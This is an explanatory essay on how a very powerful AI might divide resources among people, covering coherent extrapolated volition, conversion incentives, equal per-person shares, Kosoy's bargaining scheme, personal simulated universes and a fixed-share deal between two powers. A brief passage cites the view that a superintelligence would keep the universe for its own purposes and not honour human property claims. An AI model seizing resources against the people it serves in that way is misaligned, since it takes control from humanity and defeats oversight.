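# Fixed resource shares and the incentive to convert other people under AI governance

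## Why winning converts could pay when an AI follows people's values

A fixed share is a guaranteed fraction of resources or bargaining power that does not depend on being in the majority. The idea comes up in debates about what a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) should do with the resources it controls when the people it serves want different things. The most obvious argument for fixed shares is that they protect minorities. They may also help with a less familiar problem. If an AI hands out resources according to what people value, everyone has a reason to change what other people value.

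Today, prices, governments and private owners determine where resources go. If AI systems come to do most of the planning and work, someone will have to decide what their output is for. The AI's owners could decide, but if the AI ought to serve everybody, its designers need a procedure. They have to specify whose values count, how the AI will learn those values (by asking people, holding votes, watching what people choose or modelling their minds), and how it will combine many conflicting wishes into one plan. The plan might give each claimant a share of computing power, energy or land, or it might consist of decisions that bind everyone, such as whether anybody may create artificial minds and mistreat them. No AI does this yet, but people who expect one to can start preparing now, for example by recruiting others to their values.

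### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known procedure of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, an AI would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought longer. His example for a single person is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A better-informed Fred would ask for box B, so giving him box A would follow his words without helping him. CEV applies the same reasoning to moral and political wishes, and to everybody at once. Arbital's reference page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, takes "everybody" to mean the humans alive now, and has the AI act only where most of them, once better informed, would predictably want the same thing. For example, if nearly all of them agreed that no machine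 should turn them into paperclips but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would stop any such machine and take no action on toppings.

Coherence in CEV depends partly on how many people want something. Yudkowsky wrote that it "increases, as more humans actively agree", and it falls as more actively disagree. It also depends on how strongly and clearly they want it, so a firm wish of 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled wish of 60 percent. CEV is therefore not a majority vote. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky made these rules optional, leaving humanity to decide whether to adopt them after the AI had started. His reason does little to make numbers matter less. He feared that a rule of compromise would be too hard to change, and thought a sufficiently strong win should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole procedure.

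One of his aims was to give people now alive no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. If the AI consults everyone, a faction gains less by seizing the laboratory that builds it. But factions could still fight over the people it consults by trying to convert them. Extrapolation gives some protection, because only conversions that survive reflection would count, and someone a sect had won over with a lie would presumably drop the belief on learning the truth. How much protection it gives depends on whether reflection leads people toward the same values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that it does, because people who start from different values and prefer to reflect in different ways could end far apart without any of them making a factual mistake. If that is right, converting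 someone can change the values they hold even after reflection.

An AI could also change other people's values on a majority's behalf. Yudkowsky described a world where 80 percent of humanity turns out to be selfish even on reflection and 20 percent cares about fairness. The 80 percent might vote to take away the 20 percent's say, or to make them grow up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

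### A society of 100 people

A toy society of 100 people with 100 units of resources illustrates the incentive. Forty people are Greens and sixty are Blues. Everyone wants all the resources to go to their own group's cause and sees no value in the other's. An AI does what the majority wants.

The Blues get all 100 units and the Greens get nothing, so a more efficient way of pursuing their cause would not help the Greens. But if they converted 11 Blues, they would outnumber the Blues 51 to 49, and the AI would switch all 100 units to the Green cause.

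The conversion reward is the extra resources a faction's aims receive when one more person adopts them. Majority rule makes this reward very uneven. Ten converts produce a tie, which brings the Greens nothing if a tie leaves the old plan in place. The eleventh brings them 100 units. That averages about nine units per convert, in a society with one unit per person. The Blues already have everything, so a new Blue adds nothing, but they would lose 100 units if too many members left. They therefore have as much reason to campaign as the Greens do. Suppose each side puts effort worth 20 units into winning and keeping members before the count, and the two efforts cancel out. The Blues still get 100 units and the Greens none, so the 40 units' worth of effort has benefited nobody.

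Converts can also bring a cause more resources under rules other than majority rule. Suppose the Green cause gets f(n) units when n people are Green, and extra supporters never reduce that amount. If the rule responds to numbers, f rises somewhere, and at that point one more Green brings the cause f(n+1) − f(n) units. The sum of these gains from no Greens to 100 Greens is f(100) − f(0), because the intermediate terms cancel. So if a cause with no supporters gets nothing and a cause with unanimous support gets everything, the gains must total 100 units under any such rule. Majority rule gives the whole gain at one step, while other rules can spread it over several. To have no gain at any step, a rule would have to give the Green cause the same amount whether it had one supporter or ninety-nine.

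In an April 2013 essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compared preventing human extinction with recruiting supporters as ways to fill the future with "utilitronium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If U of the N people competing to shape the future want this, he reasoned, they have a U/N chance of deciding the future, or else get U/N of its resources. The expected result depends on the chance of survival multiplied by U/N, so the better effort is the one that raises its factor by the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percent, but might increase the number of supporters by something like 1 or 5 percent. The argument for recruiting is strongest for small movements, because 50,000 recruits would add only 0.1 percent to a movement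 of 50 million. He thought the argument also held for many other value systems, including that of a Christian who wants to save as many souls as possible.

These percentages are guesses, and he calls them hand-wavy in a footnote. But outside pressure can clearly change values. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought also points to the long history of religious conversion by conquest.

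In a note now at the top of the essay, Tomasik disowns its encouragement to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, where each party does better by acting for itself whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if all do so than if all cooperate. He credits a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Against moral advocacy* (2013) argues that changing society's long-run values in order to steer its resources would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Tomasik still welcomes arguments and thought experiments that help people find out what they really care about. He objects to purely self-promotional campaigning, which uses up resources that could have gone to projects everyone likes. He changed his mind about whether to pursue the reward for winning converts, but the reward is still there for anyone with fewer scruples, so a rule that removed it would be more useful than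 an appeal for restraint.

### Shares for persons and shares for factions

A fixed share can belong to a person or to a group. A per-person share belongs to an individual, who spends it on whatever they value. In the toy society, each of the 100 people would get one unit.

People have already proposed AI policies roughly like this. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that "universal basic compute" might one day replace universal basic income. Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, as TechSpot reported. In February 2025 he again raised the idea, this time as a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). In a policy paper published in April 2026, OpenAI favored a public wealth fund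 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and might pay them the returns directly. Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* objects that this would tie people's welfare to the fortunes of the technology industry. The most detailed proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. Leading AI firms would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a fund worth about $7 trillion, and a 5 percent annual dividend would pay each American a little over $1,000, by the estimate in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. All of these plans were designed to spread wealth, without converts in mind, and none covers more than a small part of what a very powerful AI might one day control.

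Per-person shares can be open or sealed. An open share follows its holder's values as they change. Altman's slice of computing power is open, since a person could give it to cancer research this year and to a church the next. A sealed share keeps serving the values its holder had at a fixed date. Suppose the AI in the toy society records a woman as a Blue on 1 January, and she joins the Greens in June. If her share is sealed, her unit keeps going to the Blue cause, much as a charitable trust keeps funding the purpose in its deed after the founder has lost interest.

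A faction share belongs to a group, such as a state, a religion or a movement, and doesn't change when the group's membership does. If the AI permanently granted 40 units to the Greens and 60 to the Blues, the Greens would still have 40 units whether ten Blues joined them or half their own members left. Forethought imagines a bargain between groups on a much larger scale. Most of society, which holds fairly ordinary moral views, turns the Milky Way into a utopia by their standards, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, takes all the other galaxies within reach. These would be faction shares if the boundary stayed fixed however many people later changed sides.

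### Private wants and wants about the whole world

The conversion reward exists only where people care how others use their resources. The Greens and Blues care only about where all the resources go, but many real wants are for a person's own life. Someone who wants good health, a house by the sea and time with friends needs a certain amount of resources to get them, and gains nothing when a neighbour also starts to want a house by the sea. The neighbour's demand may even raise the price. If all 100 people in the toy society wanted only a good private life, and one unit each was enough to pay for it, there would be no causes to recruit for and no conversion reward.

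A commenter on the Arbital page drew this distinction in response to the hope that enormous growth will leave nothing to fight over. The commenter thought the hope was sound to the extent that people want happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world at large, and those preferences are almost bound to conflict because satisfying any of them takes resources.

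Most people have wants of both kinds, and the balance may shift as they get richer. Forethought argues that self-interested wants are usually satisfied quickly, while altruistic and ideological ones are satisfied slowly or never, so additional wealth tends to go to the latter. If private life in the toy society takes 20 of the 100 units, the majority controls the other 80. If resources then grow a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, while the amount needed for good private lives rises tenfold, to 200, the majority controls 99,800 units, and 11 converts are worth almost all the resources.

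The behaviour of today's rich gives this argument only weak support. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that return. Forethought takes this as a weak sign that much greater wealth would not make people spend a much larger fraction on altruism. But the figure is inconclusive, because billionaires don't necessarily spend the rest on private comforts. Much of it stays invested, and its final use is undecided.

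Selfish and unselfish wants can both give people a reason to seek converts. Forethought mentions people who might want more and more shrines to their own image. That want is selfish, but devotees who build shrines with their own resources help satisfy it, so the person depicted has good reason to seek devotees. A vegan may ask for nothing for herself and still want nobody anywhere to hurt animals. She benefits from a convert even if the convert never spends money on the cause, because one fewer person pays for what she opposes. In both cases, other people's resources can advance or frustrate the want, so having a secure share of one's own does not remove the reason to seek converts.

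Anyone who proposes fixed shares as a defence should therefore explain whether they remove the reward for converting people or only change its size and the way factions compete for it. They should also explain what a society gives up by fixing shares, such as common projects that no single holder will fund, or the power to stop a holder from doing something terrible.

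## The case for an equal share for each person

The simplest fixed share gives every living person an equal fraction of all resources. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, considered this rule in a post on how humanity should divide its resources if the arrival of very powerful AI goes well. He rejected it, partly because it rewards people for converting others. His first answer was to ask the AI what to do, but he thought people should discuss the question beforehand, because anyone who expects a particular division will start acting on that expectation now.

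### Hubinger's four options

Hubinger described four ways to divide the resources. They could go to people in proportion to what they already control, which is roughly what will happen by default if AI systems earn profits for their owners. They could go to everyone alive in equal shares. The AI could keep control of everything and use it to do the most good, without favouring people who already exist. Or the AI could work out how much good each person had done and give them a share based on that.

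He judged these options partly by what they would encourage people to do in the meantime. If present ownership decides the future, people will compete for control of AI systems when they should be making them safe. If the AI does the most good, nobody gains by behaving well or badly, and living people may refuse a plan that gives them no special standing. He thought rewarding people for past good created the best incentives, although the people it enriched might do no further good.

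A commenter doubted that last claim about incentives. Suppose a researcher can launch a project with a 10 percent chance of saving the world, or step aside for someone with a 15 percent chance, and everyone dies if the attempt fails. If she wants the reward for herself, she will launch her own project, because nobody will be left to penalise her if it fails.

Hubinger objected that equal division would make people alive today into oligarchs ruling over everyone born later. He also objected that it would reward "trying to spread your ideals as widely as possible" and creating as many like-minded people as possible. In the toy society, a Blue who joined the Greens before the AI handed out the shares would bring them another share, as would a child whom Green parents raised in time to count. Hubinger concluded that some mixture of AI discretion and rewarding past good was probably best. He regarded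 the other two options, and rewarding past good on its own, as failures that a well-designed AI would avoid.

### The reply in defence of equal division

One commenter defended equal division against both complaints. The commenter thought the incentive to spread ideals would not matter much because too little time remained before such an AI arrived. If it did matter, the commenter added, people alive today could agree on a cooperative strategy and avoid a wasteful race.

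The shortage of time answers the worry about children better than it answers the worry about converts. Raising a child takes years and adds one person to a world of eight billion. A campaign can reach millions of adults in months, especially if the movement already has preachers, schools or television channels. The proposed agreement would also be hard to enforce. Nearly everyone tries to persuade others of something, so the parties would have to decide which kinds of persuasion to give up, and each would suspect the others of continuing under a different name. The commenter did not explain how this would work.

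The commenter's moral argument is stronger. Utilitarians might prefer the AI to use all resources to maximise wellbeing. The commenter, who isn't a utilitarian, told them that "you should pay for your utilitarianism out of your own resource share". Demanding other people's shares for it is defecting, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and gives those people a reason to defect in return. The same argument applies to any faction, including the commenter's own. Anyone who accepts an equal share gives up the chance to take other people's shares in exchange for their doing the same.

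### What an equal share would let people do

Equal shares would also save people from compromises that suit nobody. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, an essay that argues for separate "bubbles" sized according to how much each party has at stake, gives the example of three people choosing a colour for their shared apartment. Two want red and one wants blue. Mixing the paints would make the whole apartment purple, which none of them wants. The essay suggests using blue for the third of the apartment where the person who wants it spends most of their time, and red for the rest. In a population of billions, a small minority would have almost no visible effect on a mixture, but it could still have its own share.

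Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* makes a related argument about who should direct AI. It rejects the idea that a superintelligence, or a small group of experts controlling one, should decide what is best for humanity. According to Meta, the history of democracy and economics shows that people have no single objective answer to what makes the best life, so each person should have a superintelligence to direct. Meta would profit from supplying it. Giving everyone access to an AI also does not give everyone equal resources for it to use, so a billionaire and a pauper with identical assistants would still get very different results.

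If the matter within humanity's reach amounts to about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, dividing it equally among eight billion people would give each person two and a half galaxies. Few people have plans for resources on that scale. In the comments on *Sanctuary for Humans*, a proposal to reserve the Earth or the Solar System permanently for people now alive, one participant wanted individuals to have a say over their share of the universe and especially over their own minds. Another asked how anyone could give most of a galaxy to a person who believes the Earth is flat and the stars are fake. An AI that tried to act on confused instructions would produce something nobody wanted, and the result would depend heavily on how its designers had built the controls.

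The defender answered that people could have a say without having unlimited control from the first day. They would have a vast amount of time to become wiser and better informed, and anyone who had no use yet for their computing power could rent it out. The critic thought somebody would still have to decide how to upgrade billions of people into competent owners of galaxies. That choice could shape their values as much as any missionary does, because an adviser who makes a person wiser has many opportunities to make that person agree with the adviser.

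Equal shares may also become unequal over time. In the epilogue to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which AI development goes well, people can sell their claims on space for assets on Earth, and the wealthy buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that resources on this scale extend people's lives, so someone with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. It compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary citizens received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control. It proposes banning all transfers, including loans against the share and thousand-year leases. Laws already forbid people from selling their organs and, in the United States, most pension rights.

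A ban on sales would stop the rich from buying shares, but a preacher could still persuade owners to use their shares for his church. The owners would keep legal ownership and instruct the AI to build cathedrals. If anything, the ban would make persuasion more valuable, because a faction that could no longer buy galaxies would have to win over their owners.

None of these plans works unless the AI respects people's claims. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that it would, and expects a superintelligence to keep the universe for its own purposes rather than hand it to a less intelligent species that might one day replace it. A commenter replied that an AI might keep following its developer's written specification, including instructions to obey national law, in which case money and property could survive. But that property would still be divided as unequally as it is today, so equal shares would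 have to be introduced deliberately.

### Private utopias and Kosoy's bargain

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a more exact scheme in a 2021 online discussion with the essayist Wei Dai. Dai feared that most people get their moral beliefs from competing for status within a group and have little interest in whether those beliefs are right, so an AI that faithfully served them might produce a terrible future. Kosoy replied that any reasonable way of combining people's values should do at least as well as giving each person a private utopia, which the AI would build to that person's taste and keep as isolated from the others as that person wished.

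Dai wondered how isolated worlds could satisfy people who spend so much of their lives competing for status. Kosoy replied that a private utopia could contain any number of people created by the AI, and that groups who agreed on a utopia could share one. She meant private utopias as an easily imagined lower bound, and thought a good bargain could improve on them.

The parties to the bargain, whom she called users, are the people alive when the AI starts up. She included only them because the AI can reliably identify only people who already exist, and because only their agreement is needed to launch it. How well people born later fared would depend on what the users wanted for them.

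Every bargain needs a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Kosoy set it at everyone dying, because she assumed an unsuccessful AI would kill everybody. Each user must then get something at least as good as death. She mentioned another possible disagreement point, random dictatorship, in which the AI would do whatever one randomly chosen user wanted. She thought it had both advantages and disadvantages.

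Dai asked what would happen to a person whom a large group wanted to punish. Kosoy admitted that a single bargain might not protect that person, and a version of the toy society shows why. Suppose all 100 people can have lives worth 10 points each, with death worth 0, but 99 of them hate the remaining man, and each of their lives would be worth 10.5 if his fell to 1. Nash bargaining, the best-known bargaining rule, picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, which here is death. Harming the man multiplies this product by 1.05 for each of the other 99 people, or about 125 in total, and divides it by 10 for his loss. The product grows more than twelvefold, so the rule favours harming him. He would still be better off than dead, but much worse off than in a private utopia.

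Kosoy thought another standard rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, would do better. It measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most that person could have gained, and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. In this society, the rule would lead to a lottery with about a 5 percent chance of harming the man, which gives everyone about 95 percent of their best result. He is much safer, but still faces some risk because other people hate him.

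### Two rounds of bargaining

Her improved scheme has two rounds. In the first, the AI ignores what users want for one another's lives. It does this by replacing each user's utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world according to how much the user likes it, with a modified one:

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

Here i is a user and u is that user's utility function. xᵢ stands for everything user i experiences, x₋ᵢ for everything all the other users experience, and y for anything else that people care about but nobody can observe directly. x′ stands for any set of experiences the other users could have had, and "max" picks the set user i would like best. Dᵢ is the operation that turns the old utility function into the new one. Kosoy called it "denosing" because it removes nosy preferences. The right-hand side does not contain x₋ᵢ, so how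 other people actually live does not affect the result. The formula calculates user i's score as if everyone else were already living exactly as user i would like.

The bargain then proceeds as follows.

1. The users bargain with their modified utilities, Dᵢuᵢ, and with everyone dying as the disagreement point. They reach a provisional plan, μ₀, which may include lotteries.
2. The AI calculates how much each user would really like that plan, nosy preferences included. For user i this is dᵢ = E[uᵢ], the average of the user's original utility over the plan's possible results.
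3. The users bargain again with their original utilities, and the numbers dᵢ replace death as the disagreement point. This produces the final plan, μ₁, in which nobody gets less than their dᵢ.

Suppose two users, Ann and Ben, each get 10 points from a good private life and 0 if everyone dies. Ann would gain 1 more point by hunting foxes in her world, but Ben would lose 5. Ben would gain 1 more point by putting on plays in his world that mock Ann's religion, but Ann would lose 5.

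In the first round, the AI scores Ann's life as if Ben had no interest in such plays, and Ben's as if Ann had no interest in hunting. Neither objection counts, so both keep their hobbies and score 11. Their real utilities are 11 − 5 = 6 points each, and the second round starts from these scores. Ann would fall to 5 if she alone gave up her hobby, so she will not agree to that, and Ben will not agree to give up his alone either. If both give up their hobbies, they get 10 points each, so they agree to that exchange. Kosoy expected many exchanges of this kind, in which two people each give up something that matters little to them and a great deal to the other.

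Now suppose there is no hunting and no theatre, and Ann objects to Ben living with another man. The relationship lowers her score by 2 points and accounts for 8 of Ben's 10. The first round does not count her objection, so the second starts with Ann at 8 points and Ben at 10. Ending the relationship would raise her to 10 and lower him to 2. He refuses, and she has nothing to offer that is worth 8 points to him. A thousand people with Ann's objection could not force him either, because he would still be entitled to his 10 points. The same entitlement protects the hated man in the society of 100.

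But Ann has no such protection if she cares too much about how other people live. If Ben's relationship lowered her score by 12 points instead of 2, she would start the second round at −2, which she considers worse than everybody dying. Kosoy's first disagreement point guarantees each user a life better than death only when the AI leaves out what that user wants for others. People with strong wants about others' lives, whether terrible or admirable, could therefore have good reason to reject the scheme. The rule that protects Ben would also protect someone who used a private world for cruelty.

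### Why everyone might accept it

Kosoy wanted a bargain that she could accept, that nearly everyone else could accept if they thought it through honestly, and that would satisfy the people powerful enough to obstruct it. She used "acceptable" to mean much better than extinction, and good enough that starting a war or an AI race to get something better would not be worthwhile. She also wanted the bargain to use every opportunity to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off, and to be obvious enough that people could settle on it without long negotiations. She did not claim that it would produce the best possible world by any particular moral theory.

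Her other reason was fear of majorities. She asked what would happen if most people were disgusted by gay sex and wanted it banned everywhere. She would rather tolerate things she disapproved of happening far away "than allow other people to control my own life". Under majority rule, people who wanted a ban would have good reason to recruit others until they had enough votes. In Kosoy's first round, they could recruit everyone except the couple having sex and still be unable to stop them.

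The scheme leaves some reasons to seek converts. Denosing covers only what other users experience, and many causes are about something else. If the Greens want forests on distant planets that no user will ever visit, those forests belong to y, and a Green's wish for them counts in both rounds. Kosoy also said that her bargaining system gives large groups an advantage over small ones, so a faction could still gain by growing before the AI starts up. Growing later would not help, because the users bargain only once and the AI works from the values they held at the time.

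Kosoy suggested a stronger version for people whose demands would wreck the bargain. It would calculate their utility as if y, too, were exactly as they wished. Some negative utilitarians, for example, care above all about reducing suffering and might honestly prefer a dead universe to a happy one with some pain in it. A commenter worried that this version would also discount the views of altruists with reasonable fears about future suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to anyone who would truly insist on extinction, and thought there were few such people. But someone would have to decide whose views were extreme enough to discount, and a faction that could influence that decision might not need to convert anyone.

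Users could also lie about what they want. Kosoy did not think her bargain was strategyproof, which would mean that nobody could gain by misreporting their own preferences. She proposed giving every user an AI lawyer to argue on their behalf, so that skilled negotiators would have no advantage and nobody would need to lie to their own lawyer. Dai pointed out that the lawyers would still lie to one another. To rule out a tolerable outcome, a lawyer could claim that its client would rather die than accept it. If enough lawyers did this, no acceptable outcome would remain and the bargain would fail. Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution. She suggested that the AI might instead examine scanned copies of users' minds, use perfect lie detectors, or learn people's values from records made before anyone had a reason to mislead it. Using old enough records would also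 defeat late campaigns for converts.

### One simulated universe per person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe instead of having people bargain. Yampolskiy divided the problem of serving humanity's values into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everybody can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumed that researchers would find a way to do the first. He thought the second was probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposed skipping it. A superintelligence would run each person's universe and keep adjusting it to what that person would want on reflection, which is similar to applying CEV to a single person.

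These universes would be so detailed that their owners could not tell them from the physical world. Owners could be kings or slaves, live in danger or in comfort, and share their world with characters who seem to be people but are not conscious. Owners could enter as software copies of themselves or stay in their biological bodies while robots looked after them. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could support trillions of such simulations, more than a hundred for every person alive.

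Yampolskiy listed several advantages of personal simulated universes. Nobody would have to compromise even on small details, people could undo actions they regretted, and if the AI running one universe failed, only that universe would be damaged. The last advantage is limited because some superintelligence would still have to run the physical world and divide its resources among the simulations, which Yampolskiy recognised as an open problem. He also worried that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other people's universes, and that living in a fake world could cause psychological harm. To prevent that harm, he suggested making residents forget that they were in a simulation.

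Yampolskiy's universes are open shares in the sense used in the previous section. He would let people visit one another's universes and pick up new values there, and their own universes would then change to match. People could also share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, with a right to "divorce" if the arrangement failed. A missionary who wants as many universes as possible to follow her faith could therefore visit other people's universes to convert them, and each convert would further her goal.

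### How much people care about distant events

Yampolskiy qualified his argument, writing that personal universes are better for everyone except agents who value "decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents", meaning those who want other people's universes to suit their owners less well. This exception must cover many ordinary and generous people as well as spiteful ones. The vegan from the previous section does not wish meat-eaters ill, but if some of them keep animals that can suffer, she can get what she wants only if their universes suit them less well. The missionary is in the same position until she has converted everyone.

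Some wants are also about the physical world, and no simulation can satisfy them. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* observed that a virtual beach needs only enough detail to convince the person lying on it, while a mathematician who asks whether a conjecture is true wants the real answer. Similarly, a simulation in which the Amazon rainforest survives does not satisfy someone who wants the actual forest to survive. If the AI makes her forget that she is in a simulation, she will be content, but the forest may still be gone.

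Kosoy's scheme can accommodate people who care more about others, because the second round gives weight to preferences about other people's lives whenever an exchange is possible. But she too expected these preferences to be weak. She thought most people care little about what happens far from them, whether or not the distance is physical, so a private utopia is close to the best result for each person by their own standards. She suspected that people often claim to care more than they do because it requires no sacrifice and makes them look good. People can vote to ban others' private conduct without giving anything up, and far fewer might support such a ban if they had to give up part of their own utopia in return.

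Dai thought the private utopias could be a disaster for anyone who cares about the whole universe. He guessed that for a utilitarian they might lie midway between extinction and a true utopia on a logarithmic scale. If extinction were worth 1 unit and the best possible future 10³⁰, the midpoint would be 10¹⁵, a quadrillionth of the best. Kosoy replied that she was not a utilitarian and that hardly anyone else was. If most people did turn out to be utilitarians, the bargain would serve them well, because it would combine their values.

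Dai was not a committed utilitarian either. He did not know what his values were or should be, and he wanted a future that would not hugely disappoint him if he concluded, after very long reflection, that something close to utilitarianism was right. Kosoy believed that people's values were largely genetic and unchangeable, and that most moral argument was about what people pretend to value. If she is right, few people can be genuinely converted, and attempts to convert them pose little threat to a system of equal shares. But if Dai is right that moral beliefs follow the status games people happen to play, a faction that changed the game could change what millions of people asked the AI to do with their shares.

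## The case for fixed shares between powers and factions

Kosoy wanted her bargain to satisfy anyone powerful enough to obstruct it. If a few governments, companies or movements have that power when very powerful AI arrives, they may divide the future among themselves without consulting anyone else. Each would then hold a faction share. Some writers expect this, and some recommend it, because the likely alternative is a contest in which one side takes everything.

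### A race between two powers

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the case for a fixed-share deal with a numerical example. The example is set before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that one country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take nearly all future resources. Suppose the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today and have an even chance of gaining that advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Alternatively, they could agree beforehand to take 5,000 each.

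On average, the two options are almost identical. A half chance of 10,000 units and a half chance of 1 come to 5,000.5, which is half a unit more than the deal offers. But Forethought assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A logarithm has this property:

u(r) = log₁₀(r)

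Here r is the number of units a country holds and u is how much it values them. Winning is worth log₁₀(10,000) = 4 and losing is worth log₁₀(1) = 0, so at even odds the race is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. A country would value a guaranteed 10² = 100 units just as much, and the even split guarantees it fifty times that amount.

If a country's chance of winning is p, the race is worth 4p to it, and it will accept any guarantee above 10^(4p) units. Half of everything is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, so the country prefers an even split when 4p is below 3.7, or p is below about 92 percent. The same limit applies to its rival, so both accept an even split when the country's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range, the favourite would rather race than take half, but it would still settle for a larger share.

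| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Least the other side will accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The weaker side may freely accept a deal that leaves it with less than it had before. Once its chance of winning drops below 25 percent, it will settle for less than the 10 units it already has. With a 10 percent chance, it would accept 3 units, giving up 70 percent of what it owns, because racing would be worse. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, explains that this can happen in any bargain because each party is guaranteed only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. A stronger rival may be able to push that below what the party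 had before they met. Mohseni writes about humans bargaining with AI systems, but the point comes from general bargaining theory and also applies to states.

### Why sign early

Forethought argues that the two countries should agree as soon as they can, because the gains from a deal shrink on average as they learn more. If both sides reason well from the same information, their estimate of the odds today equals the average of the estimates they might hold next year. News can move the odds either way, but the surplus in the last column of the table falls faster when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even. Suppose the favourite has an 80 percent chance today, and a year of news is equally likely to move it to 65 or 95 percent. The surplus is now 8,409 units. In a year it will be either 9,577 or 3,689, an average of 6,633, so waiting reduces the two sides' combined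 surplus by almost 1,800 units on average.

The favourite might still want to hold out, since its terms tend to improve if it waits. The weaker side can then offer it more of the surplus now, so that both do better than they would expect to by waiting.

Forethought also thinks that outsiders should welcome an early deal. A single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave no way out, whereas two systems would allow comparison, competition and trade between different moral views. Anyone unsure which values are right has a reason to prefer a mixed future. These benefits depend on the countries being fairly evenly matched when they sign. A favourite with a 99 percent chance of winning keeps at least 91 percent of everything, so one power would still control almost all of the future.

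The gains also depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A power that valued every unit equally would prefer the race to fixed shares by half a unit. Some ideological movements may value resources in this way, since their wants are harder to satisfy than private ones. These movements also have the strongest reasons to seek converts, so the factions that most need restraining may gain least from the insurance that fixed shares provide.

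Movements that value every unit equally would still gain from avoiding the damage a race does. In the model, one side always wins, but a hurried race might produce an AI that nobody controls. With a 20 percent chance of a disaster that left both sides with 1 unit, each side's chance of winning would fall to 40 percent. The race would then be worth about 40 units to a country with logarithmic utility and about 4,000 to a movement that valued every unit equally, so the movement too would prefer a guaranteed 5,000.

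The assumption that losing means getting almost nothing is also doubtful. The essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* guesses that the great majority of people, including those usually called bad actors, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing people. Suppose each side in the race considered the other's resources a quarter as valuable as its own. Losing would then be worth 2,500 units, the race 5,000 and an even split 6,250. Both sides would still prefer the split, but it would be worth only 25 percent more than the race, compared with fifty times as much in the original example. If that guess is right, there is less reason either to fight for a share or to rush into a permanent division.

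### Keeping the agreement

A country that signed at even odds may later pull far ahead. Suppose breaking the deal would win it everything with probability q and otherwise leave it with 1 unit. Breaking the deal is then worth 4q to the country and keeping it is worth 3.7, so it will break the deal once it is more than about 92 percent sure of success. This is the same threshold that decided whether to sign, because the country faces the same choice with new odds. A country that valued every unit equally would break the deal at little more than 50 percent.

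States usually keep treaties partly to protect their reputations and avoid sanctions. Neither matters much, as Forethought points out, to a state that is about to dominate everyone who could punish it, so ordinary penalties would not stop it from breaking a deal. Mohseni describes a further problem, drawing on earlier work about the causes of war. If one country is gaining on the other, its promise to honour the present terms after it has pulled ahead is hard to believe. Its rival may strike first, while it still has a chance of winning. A deal could therefore collapse before anyone broke it, because the side falling behind expected the other to break it later.

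One remedy Forethought suggests is that the two countries could grow in step, so that neither gets near a decisive lead, and answer small violations with small retaliations. This works only if each can see what the other is building, if no single violation can settle the contest, and if both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on satellites and inspections to let each side check the other's weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, which kept each side vulnerable and so made cheating less attractive. AI powers might similarly keep the means to disable each other's systems. But a decisive advance in AI might be much easier to hide than a missile silo, which satellites can photograph.

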